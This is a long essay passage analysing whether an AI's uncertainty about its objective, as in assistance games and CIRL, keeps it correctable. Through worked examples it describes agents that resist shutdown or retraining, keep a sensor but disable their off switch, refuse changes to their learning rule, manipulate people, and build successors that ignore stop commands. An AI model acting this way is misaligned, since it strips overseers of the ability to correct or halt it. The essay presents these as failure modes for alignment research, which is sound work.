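Vendrov thinks the argument treats two problems as one. In the Arbital example, the AI gives the true human utility function zero probability, which no advocate of objective uncertainty would recommend. He instead includes the true function among the candidates and asks whether the AI is right to think that shutdown would be bad for people. If it is, its resistance benefits them; otherwise it has made a factual error, and a more capable AI should make fewer of those. He thinks the remaining problems are misspecification and the burden of keeping a system's beliefs accurate. He takes that burden seriously because developers are likely to select AI systems more for acting effectively than for having true beliefs.

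The worked example supports Vendrov when the true function is on the list. The AI's 90 is then a fair estimate of what people will get, including the 10% risk that they get nothing, and they would get only 60 if they switched it off. Vendrov is therefore right that the harm in the −100 case comes from the prior. Further learning only makes the AI act on that prior with more confidence.

Still, better reasoning will not find a hypothesis missing from the prior if the AI's standard for being right about its objective comes from that prior. As the AI grows more capable, it will work out more accurately what its prior and the evidence together imply. The designers hoped that uncertainty would protect them if they made a mistake, and a wrong prior is one of the mistakes they are most likely to make. Christiano takes the argument to show that, even with uncertainty, researchers still have to find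 a way of learning values that eventually gives the right answer.

Russell told Alexander that the critics' AI could become completely certain of a very bad objective only if someone had built in a prior that allowed nothing but paperclips in three colours. He said an AI with a weak prior over many possibilities would converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. He added that an AI whose objective was slightly off, so that people got 99.9% of the utility they could have had, would probably still serve them far better than their own unaided efforts.

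The last point depends on what "slightly off" means. Alexander wrote about an objective 1% or 0.1% different from the true one, whereas Russell measures the difference by its results, so an objective that gets people 99.9 out of a possible 100 is good enough. But an objective can match people's on almost every question and omit one thing, such as whether anybody is free to leave. A strong optimiser may then sacrifice that thing completely, and the outcome could be worth −100. Yudkowsky expects errors of this kind. He holds that any rule people currently know how to state will, after updating on all the evidence worth collecting, yield an average objective whose pursuit would destroy everything people value.

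Alexander declined to judge between them, but thought the main question was whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky proved his answer. Russell can show that an AI will recover from early mistakes if its prior includes people's true preferences and its model of human behavior is sound. Yudkowsky's claim covers every rule anyone can now state, and he supports it by offering to show how any particular proposal would kill people. An assistance game that people could specify and check would be a strong counterexample to his claim, though it would have to work in a world far more complicated than a choice among three functions.

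### The toddler and the thousand years

Shah accepts that an ideal assistant will sometimes refuse to be switched off, and thinks it should. Shah's analogy is that parents who wanted the best for their toddler would not kill themselves because the toddler, in a fit of anger, wished them dead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used a similar example, in which a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They thought it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the child could hardly recognise a fault or respond to one.

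They also worked out when a robot should stop offering the switch to a person who makes mistakes. For a robot whose belief about the action's value U has mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

The derivative π′(U) measures how sharply the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. The second term doesn't vanish if she sometimes overrules good actions by mistake, so Δ becomes negative while the robot still has some doubt.

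A simpler case shows when deference ends. Suppose an action is worth either 10 or −10 to a person who judges which it is correctly nine times in ten. A robot that gives probability p to the good case expects 20p − 10 from acting and 10p − 1 from asking her, so asking is better only when p is below 0.9. In general, this robot stops asking when its confidence that the action is good exceeds her accuracy. Shah's parents are far more reliable than the toddler, and if a superhuman assistant were that much more reliable than adults, it would not obey them under the same rule.

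Shah also responds to the worry that a fully updated assistant becomes an optimiser with one fixed goal. He thinks people distrust fixed goals because they expect to write them down wrongly, whereas the assistant will spend a long time getting its goal right. If it had a billion years to optimise the universe, spending a thousand of them to learn one bit of information about the reward would use a millionth of the time. The delay would be worthwhile if that information had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result.

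The arithmetic works if value accumulates roughly evenly over the billion years. It gives a good reason to expect the assistant to be patient and not do anything irreversible on a guess. But the same reasoning applies to an AI that has refused to shut down, which would also spend its thousand years learning. If that raised its reliability from 90% to 99.9%, resisting would be worth 99.9 in the table instead of 90. Patience therefore makes a well-specified assistant safer but also gives it more reason to resist shutdown.

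For Shah this is acceptable because he is describing an assistant whose reward space and model of human behaviour are exactly right. He says nobody knows how to specify these, so assistance games are not a solution to alignment. He also concedes that the approach may have very narrow safety margins, partly because people would lack an off switch they could rely on. A slightly wrong model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences might produce a slightly wrong reward, which might still lead to an existential catastrophe. But he doubts that a small mistake would easily lead an AI to approve of murder, since there is so much evidence that people do not want to be murdered. That is a fair point about murder, but there is less evidence on questions people have rarely faced, such as what they would want done with the universe over a billion years.

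Critics reply that people want an off switch mainly for the case Shah sets aside. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) says the switch is for shutting a system down when all other assurances have failed, for example when the system is ignoring its operators' instructions. The paper shows that an agent learning its reward from people need not obey a shutdown command if its set of possible rewards is wrong. With the usual patches, the agent can also gain from stopping people using the switch, from using it itself, or from building other agents that ignore it. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* relates the need for correction to ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find what is wrong and fix it. An agent that will not accept correction has a reason to interfere with that process, and without testing and fixing, engineers would have to get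 the design right the first time.

Requiring obedience only in some situations might accommodate both Shah's example of the parents and the engineers' switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls for agents that, in specified circumstances, shut down on request and do not try to prevent such requests, because different behaviour may be desirable in different cases. A car could then ignore a toddler and obey an engineer. This would settle the dispute about the superhuman assistant only if people could state the circumstances in advance and the AI played no part in deciding whether they applied. An AI that made that decision could be confident but mistaken, and ignore its programmers as the car ignores the toddler.

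### Obedience and benefit

Controlling a machine can mean that it does what is good for people, or that it does what they tell it to do, including stopping. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) measured both in the same model and found that a robot can do people more good than a fully obedient one only if it sometimes disobeys.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" models a human who gives a robot an order in every round, which the robot either follows or replaces with another action. Only the human knows her preferences. The robot learns about them from her orders, which are sometimes poor. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows an order, and "autonomy advantage" is how much better the human does, on average, than if the robot had followed every order.

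A robot's autonomy advantage is how much better it does than a robot that always obeys, so a robot that never disobeys has an advantage of zero. A robot that acts on the average of its posterior over the human's preferences has an expected advantage of at least zero, provided that its model is right. Unless the human is perfectly rational, it sometimes disobeys. As its estimate of her preferences converges on the truth, the share of her orders it obeys approaches the share that are the best available. The worse her judgement, the more she eventually gains from being disobeyed, but the longer the robot takes to learn her preferences, because her orders are noisier evidence.

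These theorems describe the same outcome as the Arbital argument, but in a favorable light. As the robot's uncertainty runs out, it obeys less and the human is better off. The system has succeeded at benefiting people, but they have lost some control over it. A LessWrong discussion, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, includes the apt phrase "aligned but not corrigible" for an AI of this kind. Yudkowsky similarly grants that a perfect rule for learning preferences would produce a machine fit to rule, but adds that the machine still would not let anyone switch it off.

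The benefit also depends on the robot's model of what the human wants. In the same paper's simulations, the autonomy advantage could turn negative when the model was missing features, a result the paper calls "rebellion regret". Suppose a robot can take three actions, which it scores on two features as (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever weights it gives the features, one of the extreme actions comes out best unless the weights cancel exactly. If the human orders the middle action, the robot will never follow her, because no preferences it can imagine would make that action better than the other two. An order to stop would fail in the same way if the robot could imagine only reasons for going forward or going back.

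Hadfield-Menell recommends an initial period of obedience, which Milli and colleagues treat as a stage on the way to robots that decide for themselves when to follow orders. The important question for control is who decides when that period ends. A robot whose model is missing something will still become confident, possibly before its overseers know that anything is wrong.

### How soon the incentive runs out

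Some defenders of objective uncertainty accept that deference ends once the AI has learned enough, but doubt that this matters soon. They think uncertainty could solve the control problem on the middle reading of "solve", because a superintelligence with complete knowledge of human preferences may be a long way off, and systems that still have much to learn could be useful and correctable until then.

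The length of that period depends on how much the agent still expects to learn. *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* measures this by expected information gain, the amount by which the agent expects its beliefs to shift. It cites a theorem that this gain goes to zero "pretty fast" for an agent that learns from the results of its own behaviour. The total information the agent can expect to gain over all time is probably finite, so the gain per step must eventually shrink. By then the agent needs a fairly good grasp of what people want, but not the best possible one. A household robot doesn't need to find the ideal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans often enough.

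One objection to this argument is that people are slow to work out what they want, and Shah's thousand years suggest that a patient agent would keep asking for a long time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add in a footnote that an AI may lack some fact about the world that people know, which gives it a reason to listen even if it knows their preferences exactly. But the AI can listen without accepting shutdown, since it can stay on and ask about the missing fact as easily as about their preferences.

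How close an AI is to full knowledge also matters less than how close it is to the break-even point. The AI in the worked example would resist as soon as it expected to reach 60% reliability, and the robot with the fallible human stopped asking at 90%. An AI that can foresee its later learning may stop deferring before it has done most of that learning, and the Arbital article suggests that human-level reasoning, or perhaps less, would be enough for that. The defenders' hope is therefore most plausible for systems that cannot plan that far ahead, or that could not prevent a shutdown if they tried.

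Overseers can use the time they have to look for gaps in the robot's model. Milli and colleagues tested a robot that obeyed every order for the first ten rounds, then checked whether it would have followed each of those orders if that order had been its only evidence. The robot used a simple estimate of the human's preferences, the one that made her orders most likely. With this estimate, a robot should nearly always follow an order that is its only evidence. If it often would not have, its model was probably missing something, so it kept obeying. When the model was missing features, this robot did better than one without the test, and when none were missing it did just as well.

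"Should Robots Be Obedient?" finds no comparably simple test for a robot that acts optimally on its whole posterior, the one the theorems describe. The designers also wrote in the rule that made the robot obey for the first ten rounds, and it would have followed that rule however sure it was of its objective.

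## Whether the agent would let its starting assumptions be changed

An agent that is uncertain about its objective has a prior over possible objectives and a rule for learning from people, and evidence changes neither. The robot that obeyed for ten rounds had no control over them, because its designers wrote its code. A more capable agent might be able to rewrite its own code, or stop people from rewriting it. People could then correct the prior or the rule only if the agent let them.

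In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares the arrangement to sealing your utility function in an envelope, locking it in a safe deposit box, and telling the AI to maximise whatever is inside. If the AI guesses paperclips, you can tell it that the answer is staples, and it will switch. But nothing it learns about the contents gives it a reason to stop maximising whatever is in the envelope.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) reject uncertainty as a way to make AI correctable. They imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and who expect to be able to stop it by saying that they are dissatisfied. The AI would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about which drug to use, but not about whether to maximise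 satisfaction, which was the programmers' mistake.

### What a change of rule is worth to the agent

Suppose an assistant manages Alice's evenings and thinks it equally likely that she enjoys spending them on social media or wishes she could stop. It scores 100 if it acts on the right answer and 0 if it acts on the wrong one. According to its learning rule, she will scroll all evening 95% of the time if she enjoys it and 5% of the time if she wants to stop. After watching her for one evening, it expects to be right 95% of the time, so its expected score under its present rule is 95.

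The developers then realise that people who want to stop are often the ones who scroll longest, so they try to swap the two percentages. The new rule would make the assistant draw the opposite conclusion from every evening. Judged by its current rule, it would then be right only 5% of the time, so it values the new rule at 5 points and the current one at 95. It therefore prefers its current rule by 90 points out of 100, even though it has no idea what Alice wants. If the developers are right about her, she loses 90 points when the assistant refuses the change.

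Arbital describes this as the shutdown problem reappearing one level up. By default, the AI treats an attempt to change how it learns its goal as it would treat an attempt to change a fixed goal. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that instead of accepting the change, the AI might remove the mechanism that adjusts its preferences or manipulate people into giving answers that are easy to satisfy. It might also work out where its learning will end and ignore people who say they made a mistake in setting up that learning.

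The assistant could treat the developers' attempt to change its rule as evidence that the rule is wrong, and accept the change once it thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. But it would need an assumption about how often developers propose good changes, and the developers might have got that assumption wrong too. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* loosens the assumptions of the off-switch game one at a time, and a commenter on the essay makes a similar point. Assistance games let people correct the AI at one level, its beliefs about its objective, and the commenter would like people to be able to correct it at every level.

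### What the agent would keep when it redesigns itself

Whether these features last when the agent can redesign itself is a question of reflective stability. According to Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it would choose only designs that think the same way in that respect when rewriting its code or building a successor. An AI that wants only paperclips is stable in this sense, because any other kind of successor would make fewer of them. A satisficer, which accepts any plan it expects to be good enough, is not stable, because it will approve another satisficer but may also approve a maximiser whose results it expects to be good enough.

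Bayesian priors are stable by default. As Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* explains, a Bayesian agent wants its copies to have the same prior, or that prior updated on evidence. A self-improving AI will probably fix a poor grasp of general relativity without help, because the fault hinders whatever it is trying to do. It has no similar reason to fix a prior that its designers regret, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

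The agent keeps its uncertainty only while evidence is useful to it. On the first day, Alice's assistant would not rewrite itself to be sure that she enjoys scrolling, because a guess is worth 50 points and watching for one evening is worth 95. But if the first three evenings all point the same way, it will be about 99.98% sure, and further evidence can add less than 0.02 points. If running the learning machinery loses it even a tenth of a point, the assistant does better to remove it and give its successors the goal it has settled on. The assistant therefore protects its prior and rule before it has learned, and the conclusion it reached with them afterwards.

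The off switch is less likely to survive than the assistant's uncertainty. While the assistant is still learning, it has reason to detect when Alice reaches for the switch, because this is evidence about her preferences. But it needs the switch to work only if it would choose to shut down on seeing her reach for it. Otherwise it could keep the sensor and disable the mechanism that cuts the power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* sets a stricter standard, under which the agent should have a small incentive to keep its shutdown module even when its prior is wrong.

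### Successors that people can stop

Soares and colleagues also require a correctable agent to build only agents that people can correct. Otherwise, its subsystems could keep running after programmers switched off the original.

An uncertain agent might meet this requirement for a while. In the hotel example, Alice's veto was worth 8 when Rob had serious doubts and 0.5 when it was 90% sure that she would like the room. Suppose Rob writes a program to take over the bookings, and adding a stop command costs 1. Rob will include the command if it has serious doubts and leave it out if it is 90% sure. Leaving it out is better for Alice if Rob's beliefs about her are sound, but if they are not, she has lost a command that she may need.

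Soares and colleagues proved that an agent can accept its own shutdown and still have no incentive to make the systems it builds accept theirs. Their agent has one goal for normal operation and another for after someone presses its shutdown button, with a compensating term that makes it indifferent to whether anyone does. It shuts down when told. But suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and including a command that stops the machines would slow the project slightly. It will leave the command out, however small the delay and however badly the running machines score under its shutdown goal, because the compensating term always offsets the loss. This agent is certain about its objective, so the theorem does not apply directly to assistance games, but it does show that designers have to secure the obedience of the systems an agent builds separately.

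Christiano is more hopeful about successors. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argues that a corrigible agent will prefer to build agents that share its overseer's preferences, even if its own picture of those preferences is imperfect, because it knows she would like the picture to improve. The overseer also has preferences about whether the agent protects its goals from change. Something similar might work in an assistance game, where Alice's preferences can include having the last word on how her assistant learns. In the example, the assistant would accept the developers' change if it thought the last word was worth more than 90 to her, but it would have to estimate that value with the rule they want to replace. Christiano places his hopes in agents that follow the overseer's short-term preferences, because he thinks an agent pursuing her long-term values could become her adversary if it inferred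 them slightly wrong.

### A prior that leaves nothing out

Vendrov suggests a prior over every objective a computer program could express, to make sure the true objective is on the AI's list. The standard choice is the Solomonoff prior, which halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. A program 1,000 bits longer than a rival starts at odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ against it. Each observation that is twice as likely under the longer program as under its rival doubles those odds, so 1,000 such observations would make the two equally likely.

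But Bayes' rule also requires the probability of each observation if a given program were the true objective, and nobody has supplied a rule for calculating it. A sceptic replying to Vendrov asked what such a program would take as input, and how an agent with only camera images and memories of its own actions could calculate which program that evidence favours.

A wrong rule for interpreting behavior can quickly override a good prior. Suppose Alice's assistant starts out 99% sure, correctly, that she wants to stop scrolling. Under its original rule, a long evening on social media is 19 times as likely if she enjoys scrolling as if she wants to stop. After three long evenings, the assistant will be more than 98% sure that she enjoys it.

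Designers could also include several models of human behaviour in the prior. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* favours either this or some method other than Bayesian updating, because they think nobody can remove every error from a model of people without fully simulating human minds. With several models, the AI would learn which one fits, but it could choose only from those it has, and it would still need to know what counts as fitting.

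A broad prior can also make an agent vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward for a small payment. The agent pays because it multiplies the enormous reward by the tiny probability that the promise is true, and the result exceeds the payment. A short program can describe a very large number, so a prior that favours short programs can give such promises more weight than ordinary considerations. In a discussion on Arbital, one participant imagines a designer who has never heard of the problem and gives an AI a prior of this kind. The AI seems to behave reasonably during training and goes wrong once it is powerful. Since priors are reflectively stable, it would have no reason to correct its own prior.

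### Inspecting what the AI has learned

If developers had a prior that could learn what people want, they could let it learn before putting it in a powerful agent, then examine the result. When a reader suggested this, Vendrov replied that developers should certainly do so, but should also leave the AI with some uncertainty when they deploy it, because it is unlikely to have learned everything.

This would work well for Alice. The developers would see that the assistant thought she enjoyed scrolling, ask her about it, and change the rule while the assistant had no power to stop them. It would work less well for questions that nobody thought to ask. Developers can inspect the conclusions the AI has already reached, provided they can read them, but the AI will use the same rule to settle its remaining doubts after deployment. If they missed a mistake in the rule, it could do harm when the AI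 settles those doubts.

### An agent that distrusts its own conclusions

The last remedy is to build an agent that accepts correction of its prior and rule because it believes they may be faulty. According to Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, such an agent would see itself as its programmers see it, as an incomplete system that may contain design errors and that outsiders are right to correct. Arbital adds elsewhere that the agent would let its programmers correct it and would not take them apart to get information for its own updates.

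The programmers want the agent to keep expecting to be wrong. This belief is hard to give to a Bayesian agent, which corrects for any error it learns of and then trusts the result, as people do with a thermometer they know reads three degrees too high.

Death in Damascus, the puzzle about a man warned that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one, has this structure. If he plans to stay in Damascus, he has reason to think that it is the fatal city, so he should flee to Aleppo. Once he plans to flee, he has reason to think that Aleppo is the fatal city, so he should stay. An AI with a similar belief about its objective would settle on U₂, take this as a sign that U₂ was wrong, move to U₃ and face the same problem. Unlike the man, the AI can also shut down. It should do so if shutting down is worth 60 and any objective it chooses for itself will almost certainly be wrong and worth nothing.

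Arbital suggests this as a direction for research because some non-standard decision theories can represent the man's dilemma. It is an analogy, though, and a designer would still have to decide when the AI should distrust itself. An AI that always distrusted itself would shut down immediately and be useless. If the distrust switched on only when people objected, the AI would trust itself until then and might try to prevent objections. To avoid this, it would have to believe from the start that an objection would mean it was wrong, and keep this belief when it redesigned itself. An agent that thinks its reasoning is faulty may use that same reasoning to try to build a successor without the fault.

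### What the argument assumes about ideal agents

Soares and colleagues proved their theorem about successors in a model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The argument that an uncertain agent would protect its prior and its rule is informal, and it has exceptions. According to Arbital, a small difference between what an AI wants and what people want may not lead to conflict if the AI would lose more by fighting than it could gain. Conflict is also less likely if the AI's goal is a limited task that leaves most of the world alone.

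*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* describes MIRI workshops where mathematicians tried to design a toy AI that would let people change its goal by pressing a button. Nobody found a good solution. MIRI's staff expect the problem to be harder in real systems, though they acknowledge that few people have worked on it.

Both the theorem and the informal argument concern agents that maximise expected utility, and it is not clear that capable minds work this way. Commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post presenting MIRI's arguments, debated this. One pointed out that evolution has produced animals that behave very differently, and that an ideal maximiser would need more computation than the universe can provide. Intelligent people also seem to change what they want in response to evidence, whereas under the theory only their beliefs would change. A defender compared expected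 utility theory to Newton's theory of gravity, which is incomplete but still useful. Another commenter answered that physicists know where Newton's theory breaks down, while nobody has a comparable rule for expected utility.

If the sceptics are right, a capable AI might let people change its prior for reasons the theory does not describe. But the off-switch theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and without that assumption, the proof that an uncertain agent would defer to people no longer holds.

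## The objection that the approach restates the problem

If an uncertain agent protects its prior and its rule for learning from people, its designers have to get both right before they switch it on. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who designed an introductory course on AI safety, thinks they still face the original problem. He describes choosing a learning rule that ends at a desirable goal as "just a reframing of the problem of specifying a desirable goal", and calls the uncertainty a red herring. He had included CIRL in his course partly out of deference to academic opinion, and later wrote that this was probably a mistake. Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten that designers wanted to avoid having to hard-code people's preferences correctly on the first attempt, but now have to do the same with the rules for working out those preferences.

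Ngo also calls Russell's proposal a "wrong-way reduction", a term David Chapman explains in *Wrong-way reductions*, part of his online book *Meaningness*. A good reduction replaces a problem with an easier one whose solution solves most of the original. For example, someone travelling from rural California to Athens, Georgia, can fly from San Francisco to Atlanta, which leaves only a short journey at each end. A wrong-way reduction replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder or even impossible. Predicting the exact score of a match in order to predict the winner is a wrong-way reduction, because the winner is easier to guess.

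Ngo describes the proposal as both a reframing of the problem and a wrong-way reduction, but these descriptions don't quite agree. The first implies that choosing a learning rule is as hard as choosing a goal, and the second implies that it is harder, whereas Russell thinks it is easier.

### Whether a learning rule is easier to write than a goal

Russell answered Alexander with an analogy from arithmetic. Nobody could guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but a programmer can write a square-root algorithm and prove it correct. Russell said that if this only moves the problem up a level, then so does all of computer science. Yudkowsky conceded that a rule able to learn everything people want is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of what they want. But he added that nobody knows such a rule, and that it may not fit in twenty lines of code.

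The analogy also leaves out that anyone can check a square root. To check that 1.4142 is close to the square root of 2, we can square it, which gives 2.0000 to four decimal places. A programmer can prove that a method for finding the root works because "it squares to 2" defines a right answer. There is no similar test for what Alice wants. Designers can ask her about particular conclusions, but they then have to decide when to believe her answers.

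### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano turned this gap into a precise problem. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on Arbital, he removes every practical obstacle to learning what a person wants. The AI has unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a lookup table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, and thinks it is very hard even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

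Suppose the person is Alice, who spends her evenings on social media. The table shows that she will scroll tonight, what she would do if somebody hid her phone, and what she would say if asked whether she wanted to stop. Suppose she would say yes and keep scrolling. Perhaps she wants to stop but lacks the willpower, or perhaps she enjoys scrolling and says yes because she thinks she ought to. Either explanation can be made detailed enough to fit every entry in the table, so more data won't show which is right. But an assistant that accepted the first would lock her phone away, while one that accepted the second would find her better things to read.

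Two commenters on Christiano's essay disagreed about a case like this. One imagined a person with two desires, only one of which ever affects what she does, and argued that people would have to look inside her brain to find the other. The second commenter doubted that a desire nobody acts on is a real goal and thought it might be a pretence. The two could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about what she wants.

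Lawrence Chan, who worked on assistance games at Berkeley, explains in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* (2026) that any behaviour is ambiguous in this way. People may do something because it is the best way to get what they want, because a bias would make them do it whatever they wanted, or because of some mixture of the two. Formal results on inferring preferences from flawed behaviour support this. Chan says psychologists avoid the difficulty by assuming that they already know either the preferences or the biases. For example, they might assume that students in an experiment want as many dollars as possible, or that people's choices after enough reflection show what they prefer.

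Hadfield-Menell accepts that observation is not enough to determine what someone wants. He gave Filan the example of a pattern of brain activity that reliably predicts what somebody will do next. The pattern could be anticipation of ice cream or the trigger for a tic that the person dislikes and cannot stop. An observer can tell these apart only by making an assumption about what counts as wanting something.

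Christiano points out that a perfect model of a human expert would let an AI copy her, including her mistakes, but not improve on her. To do better, the AI has to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard, and for that it relies on a model of her mistakes. He calls this error model "the main affair". Ordinary training can't supply it, because machine learning usually chooses between models by how well they predict, and predictive accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

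Existing error models are simple. Some add random noise to observations of a person's actions, and others, like the model with the parameter β, assume that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Christiano objects that people are not rational agents with some noise on top. Evolution made the brain a tangle of interacting processes, and the most likely principled answer to what it optimises is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue. He expects a full account of human mistakes to be no easier to write than a full model of human behaviour. Cognitive science might eventually provide such an account, but he thinks researchers are more likely to conclude that the question was not well defined.

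A commenter suggested treating people as good reasoners with limited computing power. Suppose a person chooses not to shoot herself in the foot, but is later asked whether a very distant digit of pi is even, and is shot in the foot for answering wrongly. An AI that assumed perfect reasoning would conclude that she likes being shot when people ask her maths questions, whereas one that allowed for her limits would conclude that the question was too hard. Christiano agreed that an AI should model people as limited reasoners, but said that how to do so is an open question. The commenter's proposal relied on a suitable prior over people's goals and ways of reasoning, and he was pessimistic about finding one.

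Simple error models have been good enough so far because researchers have used them in narrow domains. A driver's aim is obvious, and her mistakes are mostly small departures from it. Christiano doubts that such models can work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, which have much wider consequences. These are also the tasks where people would most want an AI to outperform them.

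### Which failures uncertainty addresses

Christiano has a second reason for being unexcited about uncertain objectives. He thinks realistic uncertainty about what people want is very unlikely to be what leads an AI to murder everyone, since people obviously don't want to be murdered. An AI that is 99.9999% sure of this already has an overwhelming reason not to kill people if it is trying to give them what they want, and the remaining doubt adds nothing useful. If it is trying to do something else, making it less sure of their wishes would not protect them.

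Christiano prefers to define alignment by what an AI is trying to do. By this definition, an AI that means well but misunderstands its user is aligned, even if the misunderstanding does harm. Shah likes this definition because it separates an AI's motivation to help people from its competence at helping them. Uncertainty about objectives mainly improves competence. For example, Rob's doubts about the hotel were useful because Rob was already trying to please Alice.

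| Failure | Does uncertainty about the objective help? |
|---|---|
| Designers leave something people care about out of the objective | Yes, if the AI's prior has room for it and the AI can still get evidence about it |
| The AI doesn't know a particular preference, such as which pie Alice wants | Yes, because it has a reason to ask |
| The AI does something irreversible on a guess | Yes, if it can ask first or has a safe fallback |
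| The AI gains by fooling the person who rates its work | Not by itself. The AI's payoff must be what she really wants, instead of her rating |
| The AI mistakes a bad habit for a wish | No. More evidence of the habit makes it more confident |
| The prior excludes what people want | No. The AI can only choose among the wrong candidates |
| The AI has learned enough to do without people's judgement | No. Its reason to defer has gone |
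| The AI understands what people want but pursues something else | No |
| The AI faithfully serves somebody who wants to hurt others | No. It needs to take other people's interests into account as well |

The first three rows still cover serious harms. Christiano's argument is strongest for disasters so obvious that any capable AI would recognise them. It is weaker for harms like the regret that Facebook's systems did not measure, where the missing information was what people valued.

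### The defence of a precise problem statement

Shah accepts much of the objection. He calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want", and says the English version is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He says neither shows how to build a friendly AI, which depends on where the AI's capabilities come from. Christiano adds that if CIRL restates the problem, people should compare it with other statements of the problem instead of with methods for solving it.

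Judged that way, it has some advantages. Vendrov finds it helpful to show AI researchers a precise mathematical object instead of blog posts defining words like "corrigibility". Hadfield-Menell uses the model to compare strategies. A researcher can specify how the person behaves and how the robot responds, then calculate how well the pair does.

In one of his examples, a person moves around a maze while a robot watches, and the robot then acts in a similar maze. She can solve the maze as well as she can, leaving the robot to infer what she was looking for. This conveys limited information, but it tolerates mistakes because it assumes only that people's actions roughly match what they want. Or she can ignore the maze and use her moves as a code. With ten moves, each left or right, she can send any whole number from 0 to 1,023, and so tell the robot quite precisely what a square is worth. But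 if the robot confuses left with right, it will read 1,023 as 0 and 1,022 as 1. It will then rank the squares in exactly the reverse order and head for the worst one.

Hadfield-Menell, the lead author on the CIRL paper, says that a code like this turns a preference specification problem into a "preference specification specification problem", and that it is not clear this is any safer. This is close to Ngo's objection, but he uses the model to be more specific about where it applies. The objection is severe when the person and the robot rely on an arbitrary code, and milder when she demonstrates what she wants.

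The model also lets a robot learn people's goals from what they say. Under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that hears Alice describe her goals learns only how she would like it to talk. In an assistance game, it can assume that she chose her words to inform it. This matters when everyday behaviour is a poor guide to what people want. A commenter pointed out to Shah that an AI learning only from people's actions would have to rank possible futures by how much those actions make each one more likely. Yet nobody's most likely action today, the commenter noted, is to write a program that brings about utopia. Shah replied that people can tell the AI that a future of slavery would be terrible. He said the AI could not trust everything people told it, but he thought that enough work on how to interpret them might plausibly lead to acceptable outcomes.

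Conveying values through speech is easier than writing them down, because people can answer questions about cases they could never have listed in advance. But speech doesn't solve Christiano's problem, since his lookup table already includes everything Alice would say. Another commenter proposed modelling only the human limitations that matter for catastrophic or disempowering actions. The resulting AI might not know whether people would prefer a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta, but it would avoid most of the danger. This seems a more reasonable target than a complete theory of human error, though it is unclear which limitations to include.

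A good problem statement should also lead to useful research, and the record is mixed. CIRL assumes that the person knows her own preferences from the start, and stating this assumption precisely made it easy to see what to replace. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and others, 2019) drops the assumption and models a person who finds out what she likes by trying things. For example, a robot helping somebody who has never had tea or coffee should not treat her first choice as her favourite.

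In his retrospective, however, Chan says he thinks that nobody in AI safety has really built on the paper, that assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models, and that they were not very fruitful as theory either. By 2022 the much cruder RLHF had become the default. Chan is judging his own area of research, and a definition can be right even if it is hard to apply. But the defence was that assistance games help researchers make progress, and his account is evidence against that. Some work continues. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists *AssistanceZero* among recent results. The entry describes the aim as understanding what can go wrong when people take part in training, then building tools that help models learn what people want.

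### How much of the claim survives

If "solve" means guaranteeing control at every level of capability, the objection succeeds against any design that people can currently write down. Such a guarantee needs a correct model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, and nobody knows how to get such a model, even with unlimited data.

The middle reading needs much less. Shah does not think Russell plans to recover one true utility function, although he agrees in *IRL in General Environments* that it can sound that way. Shah considers uncertainty about preferences essential to the plan. Vendrov agrees with Russell that a good enough way of learning people's values would be very valuable. It would let people safely use more capable systems and gain time, perhaps for AI to help with alignment research. Christiano's argument is compatible with this, since he accepts that simple error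 models work in narrow domains. But people would have to notice when a system moved beyond the domain where its error model was good enough, and the system might not become more uncertain when that happened. Alice's assistant, for example, grew more confident with every evening she spent scrolling, whether or not its rule for interpreting her behavior was right.

The weak reading holds up best, because a definition is supposed to restate a problem precisely. It would fail if cognitive science concluded that "what does this person want?" has no well-defined answer, since θ would then refer to nothing. Christiano is pessimistic about finding a hidden set of preferences behind people's behaviour, so he instead tries to define what is valuable through a process of deliberation, guided by what the person would do at each step.

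## Whether a trained neural network would have the intended objective

Even if researchers agreed on what it means to satisfy people's preferences, they would still have to build a machine that does it, and they now build the most capable machines by training neural networks. The robot in the off-switch game weighs several possible objectives because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it that way. Nobody writes a trained network's objective into it, and the network might score well in training without weighing possible objectives at all.

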